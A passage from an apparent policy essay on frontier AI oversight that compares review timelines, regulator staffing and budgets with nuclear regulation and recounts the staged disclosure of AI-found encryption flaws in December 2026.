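One missing handover can undo a lot of good testing. Suppose the evaluator has an 80% chance of finding the danger, the company has a 50% chance of passing the warning on, and officials who hear it have a 90% chance of acting in time:

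80% × 50% × 90% = 36%

If the evaluator had to tell the regulator directly, the chance would double to 72%, even if the tests didn't improve. This reform would cost almost nothing. Companies might respond by giving evaluators less access, so a law would also have to guarantee access.

Under the strict rules, the regulator would stop all use of the model on 15 June except for repair work, and the company would need a new safety case before other use could resume. The weights would still exist, so the company would have to guard or delete them.

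### How long each step takes

Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, equated 12 months with "three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. He was worried about UK AISI because the British government had just abolished the department that housed it, and he expected the new department to take a year to settle in. The table uses the same rate of one generation every four months.

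| Step | Length | Generations of models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research on more capable ones | 14 days | 0.1 |
| US government review before trusted partners get a model | Up to 30 days | 0.25 |
| Settling in a new government department | 12 months | 3 |
| Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply | 18 months | 4.5 |
| Trump's limit for the NRC's review of a new reactor | 18 months | 4.5 |
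| NRC's review of the Vogtle reactors' licence, 2008 to 2012 | Almost 4 years | Nearly 12 |

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, just as the imaginary model came out, the company would probably release four more models before most of the law applied.

Nuclear timetables are also far too slow to copy. If five developers each released three models a year, a regulator that took 30 days per review would be reviewing one or two models at a time. With 18-month reviews, it would be reviewing 22 or 23, most of them already out of date. A regulator could keep the final review short by examining the model throughout training, much as NRC inspectors check a reactor against the criteria in its licence while the owner is building it.

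### Who would do the work

Regular inspection during training takes people, and the American testing centre has very few.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Power to stop a model or reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | About 30 | $15 million in 2026 | None |
| UK AISI | More than 100 | $80–90 million | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | €46.5 million in initial funding | The European Commission, of which it is part, can restrict or recall a model |
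| NRC | About 2,800 in 2025 | Just under $1 billion | Yes |

CAISSI's staff figure is an estimate. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people, and UK AISI itself counts over 100 technical staff. CAISSI's budget includes $5 million from a temporary loan, on top of its regular $10 million. The EU AI Office has many other jobs, so only part of its staff and money goes to frontier models.

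The NRC spends about $10 million a year for each of the 95 American reactors, although some of that pays for other work, such as supervising radioactive materials in hospitals. CAISSI has about $1 million for each of the 15 new models. If CAISSI put two resident inspectors in each of the five leading companies, as the NRC does at every reactor site, that would take a third of its staff.

CAISSI has a smaller budget than UK AISI, and Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several flaws that UK AISI found and none that CAISSI found. A House bill would write CAISSI's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most that the chamber's spending rules currently allow. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI gets. But neither sum would give CAISSI the power to stop a model.

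### A real case: the encryption flaws of December 2026

The weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December tested several of these handovers. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish and when. Britain's cyber agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, also received a briefing. The public found out in stages:

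- On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards. Outside cryptographers judged it impractical, and it had nothing to do with the secret flaws.
- On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to those newer standards. It also told them to find and remove several older encryption methods, as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported. Eight technology companies backed the advice.
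- On 3 December NIST, which writes the civilian standards, promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones.
- On 5 December the two companies confirmed that they had found the flaws.

The companies and the government withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods and the dates of discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the flaws "promptly", but nobody outside can check this without the dates.

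Secrecy made sense because the details would have helped attackers before anyone could install a replacement. In July, when its findings affected no system in use, Anthropic had published them in full in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). But in December the secrecy also caused confusion. The NSA's advisory, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), described "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, because spies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, but many people thought they conflicted. Bitcoin fell sharply, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

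Experts started guessing which algorithms were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that researchers had broken P-256, a method used across much of the internet. Another cryptographer had inferred something similar from the NSA's list of methods to remove. If they are right, people worked out the target even though how the attack worked stayed secret, so an official announcement could have named the algorithm without giving away much more.

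Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the flaws and was using them. There is no public evidence that it did. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes want a flaw to stay open. NIST has no such conflict, but its statement seems to cover only the research that Anthropic had published. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone showed NIST the secret findings. A law could require companies to report such findings to both agencies at the same time.

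Most of the response depended on goodwill. The companies chose to call the government, hold back their methods and add safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also replaced their own encryption years earlier than planned. The NSA's advice was for government networks, and private banks and hospitals could ignore it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the companies' conduct to the promises they had made in the White House accord.

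The accord may have helped, but acting responsibly was also fairly easy in this case. Both companies rely on the same encryption as everyone else, neither had to withdraw a product, and a replacement already existed. The company with the virus-making model would need much more goodwill to act responsibly, because it would have to give up a launch and restrict a tool that its own researchers were using.

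Since two companies found flaws of this kind within a few months, a third developer may find them too. If that developer is outside the United States, it has little reason to tell the US government first. It might tell its own government's spies, who could use the flaws until other people had replaced their encryption.
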